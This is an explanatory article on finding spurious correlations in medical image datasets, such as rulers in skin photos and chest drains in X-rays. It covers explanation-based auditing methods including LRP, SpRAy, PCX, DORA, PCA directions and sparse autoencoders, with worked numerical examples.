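# Auditing medical datasets for spurious correlations with explainability tools, without annotation

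## What is a spurious correlation in a medical dataset, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A medical dataset for machine learning is a collection of records, most often images, each labeled with the diagnosis that a model should learn to predict. The label may come from a biopsy, a doctor's reading of the image, or software that searches old written reports for words such as "pneumonia". During training, a neural network adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This process doesn't identify which parts of the image a doctor would count as evidence, so the network can learn to use any feature that correlates with the label.

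A spurious correlation is an association in a dataset between the label and a feature that is not evidence for it, and it may not hold in other data. Dermatologists sometimes place a small ruler beside a mole to record its size. If they do this more often with moles that worry them, rulers will be correlated with melanoma in the dataset, although a ruler has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous. The feature that carries the correlation, here the ruler, is called the confounder. In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, but machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021), a study of COVID-19 X-ray models, applies it to any feature that a person would clearly rule out. An artifact is a confounder that comes from how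 someone made or handled the image, such as a watermark, an ink mark or a black border.

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses the confounder instead of medical evidence. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the shortcut, which is in the model, from the spurious correlation, which is in the data. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain a correlation that the model doesn't use. Much of the literature uses the terms less carefully. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" as names for one phenomenon.

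Clever Hans was a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary movements of the person asking, and that it nearly always failed when it could not see that person. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to image classifiers. In its best-known example, an older type of classifier had excellent test accuracy on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, but it recognized horses by relying on a source tag that appeared in one corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag sharply reduced the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

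### Where medical confounders come from

Hospitals treat different kinds of patients, and a dataset that pools several hospitals contains those differences. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates was real, since most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Part of it probably came from the labels, because the software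 that read the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

Equipment can also create a spurious correlation within a single hospital. Mount Sinai used portable scanners from one manufacturer on its wards and from another in its emergency department, whose images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A network identified the correct department for every test image. Zech and colleagues learned of the scanner difference only afterwards, by looking through the images.

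Some confounders are traces of treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set of a large public X-ray collection had a drain. The model examined had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Performance on the cases without a drain matters more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Since a drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, it is a confounder in the loose sense but not the statistical one.

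Staff also leave marks on skin and on images. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists arrows that point at the lesion and calipers that reveal its size. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of the same 130 moles with and without violet surgical ink. With ink, the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, but AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a marker that raises most scores can leave it almost unchanged while pushing many benign moles over the fixed threshold for "melanoma".

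### A ruler in 1,000 skin images

An invented dataset has 1,000 skin images, 500 malignant and 500 benign, with a ruler in 490 of the malignant images and 10 of the benign ones. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies in which networks did use rulers as a cue for melanoma. If a model learns only the rule "ruler means malignant", it performs as follows on a test set with the same make-up:

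| Group | Images | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 490 | malignant | 490 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 10 | benign | 0 |
| Benign, ruler | 10 | malignant | 0 |
| Benign, no ruler | 490 | benign | 490 |

The ruler rule is right on 980 of 1,000 images, an accuracy of 98%, but it is wrong on every image in the two small groups. A model that examined the mole itself and was right 90% of the time in every group would score lower, so a developer who chose by test accuracy would keep the ruler rule. If the four groups were equal, with 250 images in each, the ruler rule would get 500 of 1,000 right, no better than chance, and the other model would still get 900.

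Worst-group accuracy measures this failure with a single number. It is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining the diagnosis with the presence or absence of the confounder. It is 0% for the ruler rule and 90% for the alternative.

Ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually set aside a random part of the dataset as the test set, and a random part has the same correlation as the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that scores therefore stay high during both model selection and final evaluation. A random test set of 200 images from the ruler dataset would contain about four from the two small groups, and misclassifying all four would look normal for a good classifier. Adding more images from the same clinic would not change the proportion.

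Zech and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by building training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is clear enough that the ordinary test result improved while performance elsewhere got worse.

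Testing at another hospital is the usual remedy, and it works when the correlation is absent there. But nearly every hospital treats pneumothorax with a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that exploits common medical practice may transfer well to new hospitals and still be of little clinical use, since a patient arriving in the emergency department has no drain yet. Worst-group accuracy would expose such a model, but computing it requires knowing that drains matter and which images show one.

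### Tracing one prediction back to the image

Explanation methods can help when nobody has that knowledge. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the activations aᵢ of the previous layer by weights wᵢⱼ, adds up the results and a constant bⱼ, and passes the sum through a fixed function ρ. The result is the unit's own activation, aⱼ = ρ(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ). The units between the image and the output are called internal units. Researchers often assume that those in the later layers respond to things a person could name, such as an eye or a watermark.

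An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, and software usually draws it as a heatmap over the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes such a map by starting with the output score and passing it back, layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it holds among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

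Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, in the simplest case the activation times the weight.

A toy network has three internal units, no added constants, and an output score of 7 for "malignant". Unit A has activation 2 and weight 3, so it contributes 6. Unit B has activation 1 and weight 2, so it contributes 2. Unit C has activation 1 and weight −1, so it contributes −1. Each unit's contribution is its relevance. One layer further back, A's activation of 2 came from the ruler (1.5) and the mole (0.5), so the ruler receives three quarters of A's relevance, 4.5, and the mole receives 1.5. B's activation came only from the mole and C's only from the plain skin, so the final map gives 4.5 to the ruler, 3.5 to the mole and −1 to the skin.

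Those scores add up to 7, the output the calculation started from. This is the conservation rule: total relevance stays the same on the way back, so the map divides up the whole score. The division can still be wrong. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an input with no effect on the output can receive relevance under some versions of the method. The simple rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, the shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance to be divided. Practitioners reduce this instability by adding a small constant to the denominator, but relevance is then no longer conserved exactly.

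A single map is weak evidence. Someone who inspects the maps of ten random benign images from the ruler dataset has about an 82% chance of seeing no ruler. Delzer and Bender make the general point that explanations can look valid for many images only because those images lack the confounder. This is why researchers are interested in methods that process the maps of a whole dataset, such as SpRAy, which groups similar maps together.

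### What "annotation-free" leaves out

"Annotation" can mean any of several kinds of information that people add to medical images. The model learns to predict diagnosis labels. Metadata are facts recorded alongside the image, such as age, hospital or scanner. Metadata are easy to use, but an analysis that sorts images by metadata misses any characteristic that nobody recorded, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) observes.

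Presence labels record whether an image contains a particular confounder. For *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), researchers chose seven suspected confounders in advance, including rulers, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners, and labelled the images for each. Masks mark the exact pixels a confounder covers. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) describes the labour needed to make them for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. Annotators painted over every ink mark by hand in image-editing software and fitted a circle to every darkened border. For rulers and hair, a network drew the first version and people corrected it where needed. They found 9,187 images with darkened borders, 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink. These masks cover only the artifacts on the list, and a confounder such as a scanner's colour cast has no outline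 to paint.

An annotation-free audit here means one that uses no presence labels or masks. It still uses diagnosis labels, at least to train the model, and may use metadata where they exist. Other usages of the term are narrower or looser, and may include methods that need no masks but depend on presence labels, or methods whose labels are supplied by software. The model assessment scheme in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), for example, accepts either true or inferred artifact annotations, and inferred ones introduce their own errors.

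All of these usages still involve a person. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an automatic search for problematic subgroups still requires human review. An algorithm can detect that a feature correlates with melanoma, but deciding whether the feature is legitimate evidence takes medical knowledge that the dataset's statistics can't provide. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the mole's position on the body out of their ranking of suspect features because these are clinically relevant to melanoma. They kept the data source, rulers and ink in the ranking.

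### Auditing the data or auditing a model

A dataset audit examines the images, labels and recorded attributes directly, before anyone trains the diagnostic model. If the ruler dataset came with a column for rulers, a simple count would show that 98% of malignant images have one, against 2% of benign images. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends this kind of structured check of metadata against labels. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that an auditor can examine a dataset once for a given diagnostic task, whereas a model audit has to start again with every new model. But the auditor can only count an attribute, such as the presence of a ruler, if someone has recorded it.

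A model audit investigates what a trained model's predictions depend on. It can also help us learn about the data, because a model learns to use image features that predict the label, and attribution maps can reveal features that nobody thought to record. But the audit can only reveal features which that particular model uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a deep neural network to recognise horses in the photographs with the source tags. Its heatmaps fell on horse and rider, and removing the tag left its predictions virtually unchanged. An auditor who examined only that network's horse predictions would have had no reason to suspect the tag, even though it was in the dataset.

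## How does grouping a model's explanations reveal a confounder?

Looking at each attribution map for the ISIC 2019 skin collection for ten seconds would take about 70 hours per model. Reviewers may also miss a confounder because people tend to look at the thing a picture is supposed to show. The source tags on the horse photographs in a widely used public benchmark went unnoticed for almost a decade.

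Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, automatically groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. A model that relies on a ruler for some images and on the mole for others should produce two recognizably different kinds of map.

### From heatmaps to groups

An auditor normally runs SpRAy on one diagnosis at a time, for example all images labeled melanoma. Otherwise, the groups may just reproduce the diagnoses (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring medical AI safety*).

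The auditor computes an attribution map for each image, for instance with LRP, and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each map and added up the relevance in each cell, which left 400 numbers per image. Shrinking speeds up the later steps and makes small shifts in position matter less. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same result.

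The algorithm then measures how similar the maps are to one another. A common choice, which Delzer and Bender describe, is the Gaussian similarity:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two shrunken maps written as lists of numbers, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and maps about 2.4σ apart have a similarity of 0.05. The result is a graph, a network in which each point is a map and each line between two points carries their similarity. Many implementations keep only the lines to each map's nearest neighbors and set the rest to zero. The 2019 version was simpler, giving a pair of maps a 1 if either was among the other's nearest neighbors and a 0 otherwise.

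To find groups in the graph, the algorithm computes its normalized Laplacian:

L = I − D⁻¹S

S is the table of all the similarities, D is a table with the row sums of S on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. Given a list with one number for each image, L subtracts from each number a weighted average of all the numbers, with more weight on images whose maps are similar to that image's map. An eigenvector of L is a list that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is close to 0, each number is close to its weighted average. Such a list is nearly constant within a group of similar maps but can differ between groups, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues show where the groups are.

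For example, suppose that two of four images have identical maps that highlight a ruler, the other two have identical maps that highlight a mole, and the similarity between a ruler map and a mole map is 0.05. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.095, 1 and 1. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1, 1), which every graph has, so it carries no information about the groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate the ruler images from the mole images.

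The eigenvalues also indicate how many groups there are. The auditor lists them from smallest to largest and looks for the first big jump, called the eigengap. In the example, the jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. If the ruler and mole maps had a similarity of 0.8 instead, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.89, 1 and 1. The jump would come after the first eigenvalue, and the four images would count as a single group. Real groups overlap somewhat, and if they overlap a lot, there is no clear jump.

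To assign images to groups, the algorithm places the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of a table. Each row describes one image with a handful of numbers instead of 400, and the rows make up the spectral embedding. An ordinary clustering method such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group center, can then divide the rows into groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't explain why they did this instead of applying k-means directly to the maps. Delzer and Bender suggest that one reason may be that spectral clustering works better on irregularly shaped groups.

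In the last step, a person opens the images and maps in each group, works out what they have in common, and decides whether that shared feature is legitimate evidence.

### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs and the older classifier that relied on the source tag. The eigenvalues computed from the classifier's relevance maps jumped after the third and again after the fourth, and the analysis produced four groups. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other parts of a horse-riding scene. In the other two groups it was on the source tag, in upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

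The same analysis was run on the photographs themselves and on the maps of the deep neural network that ignored the tag. In both cases the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag covers only a few pixels, so photographs that share it may otherwise look different. They were grouped together only when the analysis used the maps of a model that relied on the tag.

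This was mainly a check on the method, because researchers had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps. The new finding was about how the deep neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the strips as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this reliance on padding when they previously inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

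### Ranking a thousand classes

An auditor can inspect the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but not those of 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore extended SpRAy to handle ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They based their plots on the spectral embedding instead of the original similarities, so that the visible clusters closely match the groups the algorithm computed. They also gave each class a score, τ, which auditors can use to choose which classes to inspect first.

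The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method that compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them:

S_between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

S_within = Σₖ Σₓ (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ

Here x is one image's row in the spectral embedding, μₖ is the mean of group k, μ is the mean of all images, and the inner sum in the second formula runs over the images in group k. The method finds the directions in which the first quantity is largest relative to the second. On a single axis, this is the ratio of the first to the second. If one group has values of −1.1 and −0.9 and the other has 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio is 2 / 0.04 = 50. If the values are instead −2 and 0 in one group and 0 and 2 in the other, the group means are the same but the ratio is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The τ of a class is the average separability over several clusterings, so no one has to choose the right number of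 groups.

Several well-separated groups revealed plausible confounders. One group of garbage truck photographs shared a watermark, and the relevance lay on it. Photographs of cardboard cartons had Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark in the corner. For the class "stole", a kind of shawl, one group showed shop mannequins, with high relevance on their heads.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a likely confounder. Among the 20 highest, τ was a good indicator of which classes had one. Elsewhere it did little better than chance, and even a score in the lowest 2% didn't guarantee that a class had no confounder. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but not for deciding when to stop. These results also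 depend on the researchers' own opinion of what counts as a confounder.

τ measures how far apart groups are, and a high value can come from duplicates or from an unusual but valid way of recognizing the class. The class with the most striking score, "laptop", contained a large group of near-copies of one image, a computer-drawn laptop lid seen from a fixed angle with different patterns printed on it. Anders and colleagues count the lid as a confounder, but the images do show laptops, and one could also call this a problem of duplicated data.

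### Confounders that move

Clustering pixel maps works when the confounder appears in roughly the same place in each image. Suppose one skin image has a ruler at the left edge and another has a ruler at the bottom, and each shrunken map has one unit of relevance, all in the cell with the ruler. The two maps share no highlighted cell, so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. A third map, with its unit of relevance on a mole in the center, is equally far from both. With σ = 1, every pair has a similarity of 0.37, so the algorithm has no basis for grouping the two ruler images together. If both rulers were in the same cell, their maps would have a similarity of 1. This dependence on position is probably also why the horse tag produced separate groups for upright and wide photographs.

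The remedy is to cluster latent relevance, the scores that LRP assigns to a network's internal units as it works backward from the output to the pixels. An image network typically contains many pattern detectors, called channels, each applied at every position in the image. For each channel, an auditor can keep only the highest relevance anywhere in the image and discard its position, which is called max-pooling. If one channel responds to rulers and another to moles, both ruler images then have a 1 for the ruler channel and a 0 for the mole channel, so they are identical, and the mole image is at a squared distance of 2 from each.

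Anders and colleagues were the first to try SpRAy on latent relevance, though without pooling, and they found that the best layer depends on the confounder. The laptop lids stood out most clearly at the input, as did a group of mountain-bike photographs that shared a gray border and a watermark. The class "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer, where one group consisted of photographs of men's bare upper bodies. That group was the third most distinct of 32, behind two that contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so an auditor who opened only the top group would have missed the confounder.

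Anders and colleagues' work on ISIC 2019 started from a confounder that researchers already knew about, rather than one discovered by clustering. Colorful band-aids appear beside some benign moles and, in that dataset, only in that class. The team computed a direction in the network's internal space representing the band-aids and added it to the internal activity for every image. At a late layer, this raised the average probability of "benign mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. Doing the same at the pixel level lowered the probability. Band-aids vary in color, shape and position, so it makes sense that the network represents them better in its later layers. The result suggests where to look for such a confounder, but it doesn't show that SpRAy would have found this one if researchers hadn't already known about it.

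Pahde and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on ISIC 2019 and analyzed only the melanoma images. They clustered the pixel maps and then the max-pooled relevance from the third of the network's four main blocks. Clustering the pixel maps produced a group of images with the black circle of a microscope's field of view, which surrounds the mole in much the same place each time. Clustering the relevance from the third block produced a more varied microscope group and a group of images with rulers. Those ruler images were scattered all over the plot of the pixel maps.

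This agrees with the argument about position, but it only compares two plots and does not score how well each method grouped the ruler images. The marked images were those the latent analysis had already grouped, so the plots show that the pixel analysis missed a group the latent analysis found, but not how many ruler images both missed.

Latent relevance also helps when features overlap in the image. A color cast and a skin texture can cover the same pixels, and a heatmap can't show which of them mattered. Delzer and Bender note that a suitable internal layer may still separate them. But a person can't view scores from deep layers as a meaningful heatmap, so the auditor has to look at the images in a group to work out what they have in common, or use further tools to visualize the internal units.

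### When the shortcut is the usual strategy

Much of this work assumes that a confounder shows up as something unusual. In the invented ruler dataset, however, nearly all the malignant images have a ruler. A search for unusual groups among them would pick out the ten images without one. The ruler images would form the main group, and an auditor could easily assume that this group reflects normal behavior.

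Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, address this with prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which describe the typical predictions as well as the odd ones. Like latent SpRAy, PCX starts from the relevance of the internal units for every training image of a class. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these scores:

p(ν) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here ν is the list of relevance scores for one prediction. Each N is a bell-shaped cloud of points with center μᵢ and spread Σᵢ, and πᵢ is the share of the class that belongs to that cloud. The shares add up to 1. Each center is a prototype, a typical combination of features the model uses to predict the class. An auditor finds the units with the highest relevance in μᵢ and views example images for them. For a single prediction, the difference ν − μᵢ shows which features have more or less relevance than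 usual, and a low log p(ν) means the prediction is atypical.

In ImageNet's carton class, the prototype's most relevant feature was a gray Chinese watermark spread over the whole picture, so the model ordinarily relied on a watermark to recognize a carton. The class also had a group of outliers that showed cats sitting in cartons, and for these the model used features of the cat as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, the cat photographs got a separate one. Other prototypes showed wolves and lynxes behind fences and dogs with tennis balls. One for "Windsor tie" relied on blur, because many training photographs of ties had low resolution.

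The same problem can occur in medical data. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to endoscopy images and static noise to heart recordings, and neither clearly stood out as an outlier among the model's internal features. They recommend PCX for such dominant confounders.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether relevance or plain activity works better, since a unit can be active without affecting the prediction. They fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how often new images were assigned to the right prototype. The rate was 56% to 71% with LRP relevance, depending on the network, and 25% to 42% with average activity. An experiment by Anders and colleagues is consistent with this result. They put a small gray patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures in a dataset and searched the network's activity for outliers, but this identified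 the patched pictures barely better than chance. The patched pictures still showed real airplanes, so their overall activity was not unusual.

The auditor chooses the number of prototypes in PCX. More prototypes show finer detail, but they change more when the data change. The estimate of each cloud's spread also becomes unstable when the cloud has few images, so the ten malignant images without a ruler would probably be too few for a prototype of their own. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy also has trouble with very small groups.

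### Grouping by error instead

Slice discovery instead searches for subgroups of images on which the model makes many mistakes. Just Train Twice, a correction method that Delzer and Bender discuss, similarly treats the images that a first model gets wrong as stand-ins for underrepresented groups. On the ruler dataset, this would find the right images to inspect, the 20 on which the ruler rule fails, but a list of errors wouldn't show that rulers are responsible. Grouping by error also can't separate images that the model gets right for different reasons. In the comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the classifier that relied on the source tag had an average precision of 80.5% on horses and the deep neural network had 81.6%, so the scores didn't reveal that the two worked differently. Guessing the feature from performance can also mislead. The deep network's performance on horses seemed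 to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, but its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The horse's pose may have made the difference, since horses at hurdles are often photographed from the front in mid-jump.

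## How can a confounder be found inside the model and traced through the dataset?

Besides clustering a dataset's images by their explanations, an auditor can sort the model's internal units, often called neurons, and look for any that respond to something other than medical evidence. This search is smaller, since a layer typically has a few hundred to a few thousand units. The auditor can then use a unit that responds to a confounder as a detector, scoring every image in the dataset.

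### Units that stand apart

To learn what a unit responds to, an auditor looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These can be real images from the dataset or artificial ones made by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the unit's activation.

Doing this for every unit is slow. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, therefore proposed a way to find the unusual units first. For each unit i, the method collects several strongly activating inputs and records the average activation of every unit in the layer on those inputs. This gives a list of numbers, rᵢ. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

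d(i, j) = √(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / √2

For example, suppose a layer has two units that respond to moles and one that responds to text. The inputs for the first mole unit produce average activations of (4, 3, 0), those for the second produce (3, 4, 0), and those for the text unit produce (0, 0, 5). The cosine between the two mole units is 24/25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.14. The text unit's distance from each mole unit is 0.71. In a layer with hundreds of units that respond to skin and moles, an outlier-detection algorithm should flag the text unit.

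Bykov and colleagues tested the distance on a network trained to recognize 200 kinds of object in photographs and 10 handwritten digits. They used five outlier-detection algorithms to pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. The average AUC was 0.90 with real images and 0.89 with artificial ones, compared with 0.80 for a distance based on ordinary correlation. This was a fairly easy test, because white digits on black look nothing like photographs. Even so, one of the five algorithms reached only 0.67 with real images.

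The method also found text detectors in networks trained on ImageNet. In one network, the artificial images for a flagged unit resembled Chinese characters. When the researchers stamped random Chinese characters onto photographs, the unit's activation separated the stamped photographs from the originals with an AUC of 0.94. The network often classified the artificial images for this unit and its neighbors as "carton", the class in which earlier audits had found a Chinese watermark.

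This matters for medicine because developers often fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet, meaning they continue training it on medical images. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. One unit detected Latin text with an AUC of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards, even though fine-tuning changed every parameter. A network can therefore keep a text detector when it is fine-tuned for a task where many images have text printed on them. These AUCs do not measure whether the diagnosis depends on that detector.

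An outlier unit does not necessarily respond to a confounder. In a network trained on images paired with captions, DORA flagged six units. One responded to white backgrounds, but the others seemed to respond to rare but ordinary things. DORA can also miss a confounder. It flagged the Latin text unit only when the researchers raised the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%, and if many units respond to the same confounder, none of them is unusual enough to be flagged.

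Pahde and colleagues compared units by relevance as well as by activation. They used the same kind of table as latent SpRAy, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, but compared the columns instead of the rows. Two units are close if they matter for the same predictions. For their melanoma model, this revealed one cluster of units for rulers and another for a bluish tint. DORA, applied to the same layer, revealed rulers and white hair.

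Some confounders are easier to find by grouping the images than by mapping the model's units. When Pahde and colleagues artificially brightened some of the X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the map of units didn't clearly show the brightness, but SpRAy and PCX, which group the images, did. The team detected every confounder they considered across four medical datasets, but no single method was best for all of them. They also knew which confounders to look for, which an auditor normally doesn't.

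### Directions instead of single units

Single units are awkward to work with because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, and other units may respond to the same things. In the network with the Chinese character unit, that unit's nearest neighbors also detected watermarks, so switching off one unit would leave the others still detecting them.

A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, so they must spread each feature over several units. Suppose a ruler raises the activation of two units by 2 each, while hair raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The first unit's activation rises by 2 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a ruler from hair. But the sum of the two activations rises by 4 for a ruler and by 0 for hair. A weighted sum like this corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space.

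Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without any labels, by looking for those along which the data vary most. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used it to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each training image of a class, they multiplied every activation in the last internal layer by its weight for that class. The products, ψ(x), add up to the class score apart from a constant. PCA on these products gives a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and each direction makes its own contribution to the score:

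αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Here ψ̄ is the average over the class. Suppose there are only two products, and for one image they are 3 and 4 above average. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the second factor is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the direction's entries add up to 1.4. The contribution is therefore 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the full amount by which the image's score exceeds the class average.

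For each class, the software took the 128 directions with the most variation and generated an artificial image for each. It kept the ten directions whose images the model most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each remaining artificial image, the five training images with the highest contribution, and heatmaps for all of them. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

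One of these features was a bird feeder, visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues searched the web for photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and found ones that four ImageNet models classified as hummingbirds. Some of these photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The photographs are better evidence than a heatmap because they show that the feeder alone can trigger the prediction.

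This method has several limitations when applied to medical data. The artificial images are only recognizable if the model has been trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. With other models, the images look like noise, and the auditor has to rely on the training images. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher, who could recognize a bird feeder but might not know what counts as evidence on an X-ray. Pahde and colleagues note that methods like PCA don't guarantee that any direction will match a given artifact.

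PCA within a class has particular trouble detecting a dominant confounder, because a feature present in nearly every image varies little. In the invented ruler dataset, 98% of malignant images have a ruler, so the ruler's presence has a variance of only 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 in that class. A feature present in half of the images would have a variance of 0.25. The ruler could therefore rank low among the PCA directions even if the model depends on it for nearly every malignant image.

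### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a small number of active features chosen from a long list. In one common version, it computes

f = TopK(Wz + b), ẑ = Df

Here z is the list of original activations. The table W and the constants b give each feature a value, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The table D then rebuilds the activations from the remaining features. Training adjusts the tables to make the rebuilt list ẑ as close to z as possible. Only a few features can be active for any input, so each tends to specialize. This makes a ruler and a hair more likely to get separate features.

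In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that two existing networks produced for 909,873 CT and MRI images from 1,844 scans. BiomedParse was built for medical images, and DINOv3 is general-purpose. With ten features, they kept 87.8% of the AUC that BiomedParse's full activations achieved at recognizing anatomy, and 82.4% of the AUC that DINOv3's achieved.

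These percentages are inflated, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would count as keeping 55%. The full activations had AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912, so the ten features had AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. That is still a notable amount of the information for ten features out of thousands.

Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of these reconstructed the activations about as accurately as the ones trained on the real network, but their AUC for recognizing anatomy never exceeded 0.651. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

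A person can't easily work out what each of thousands of features represents, so Wesp and colleagues gave the task to MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text. For each feature, MedGemma was given five images that strongly activated the feature, along with metadata such as the type of scan and the body part, and wrote a short description. A separate run of the same model was then given the images with five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the correct description first for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, compared with about 20 of 100 expected by chance.

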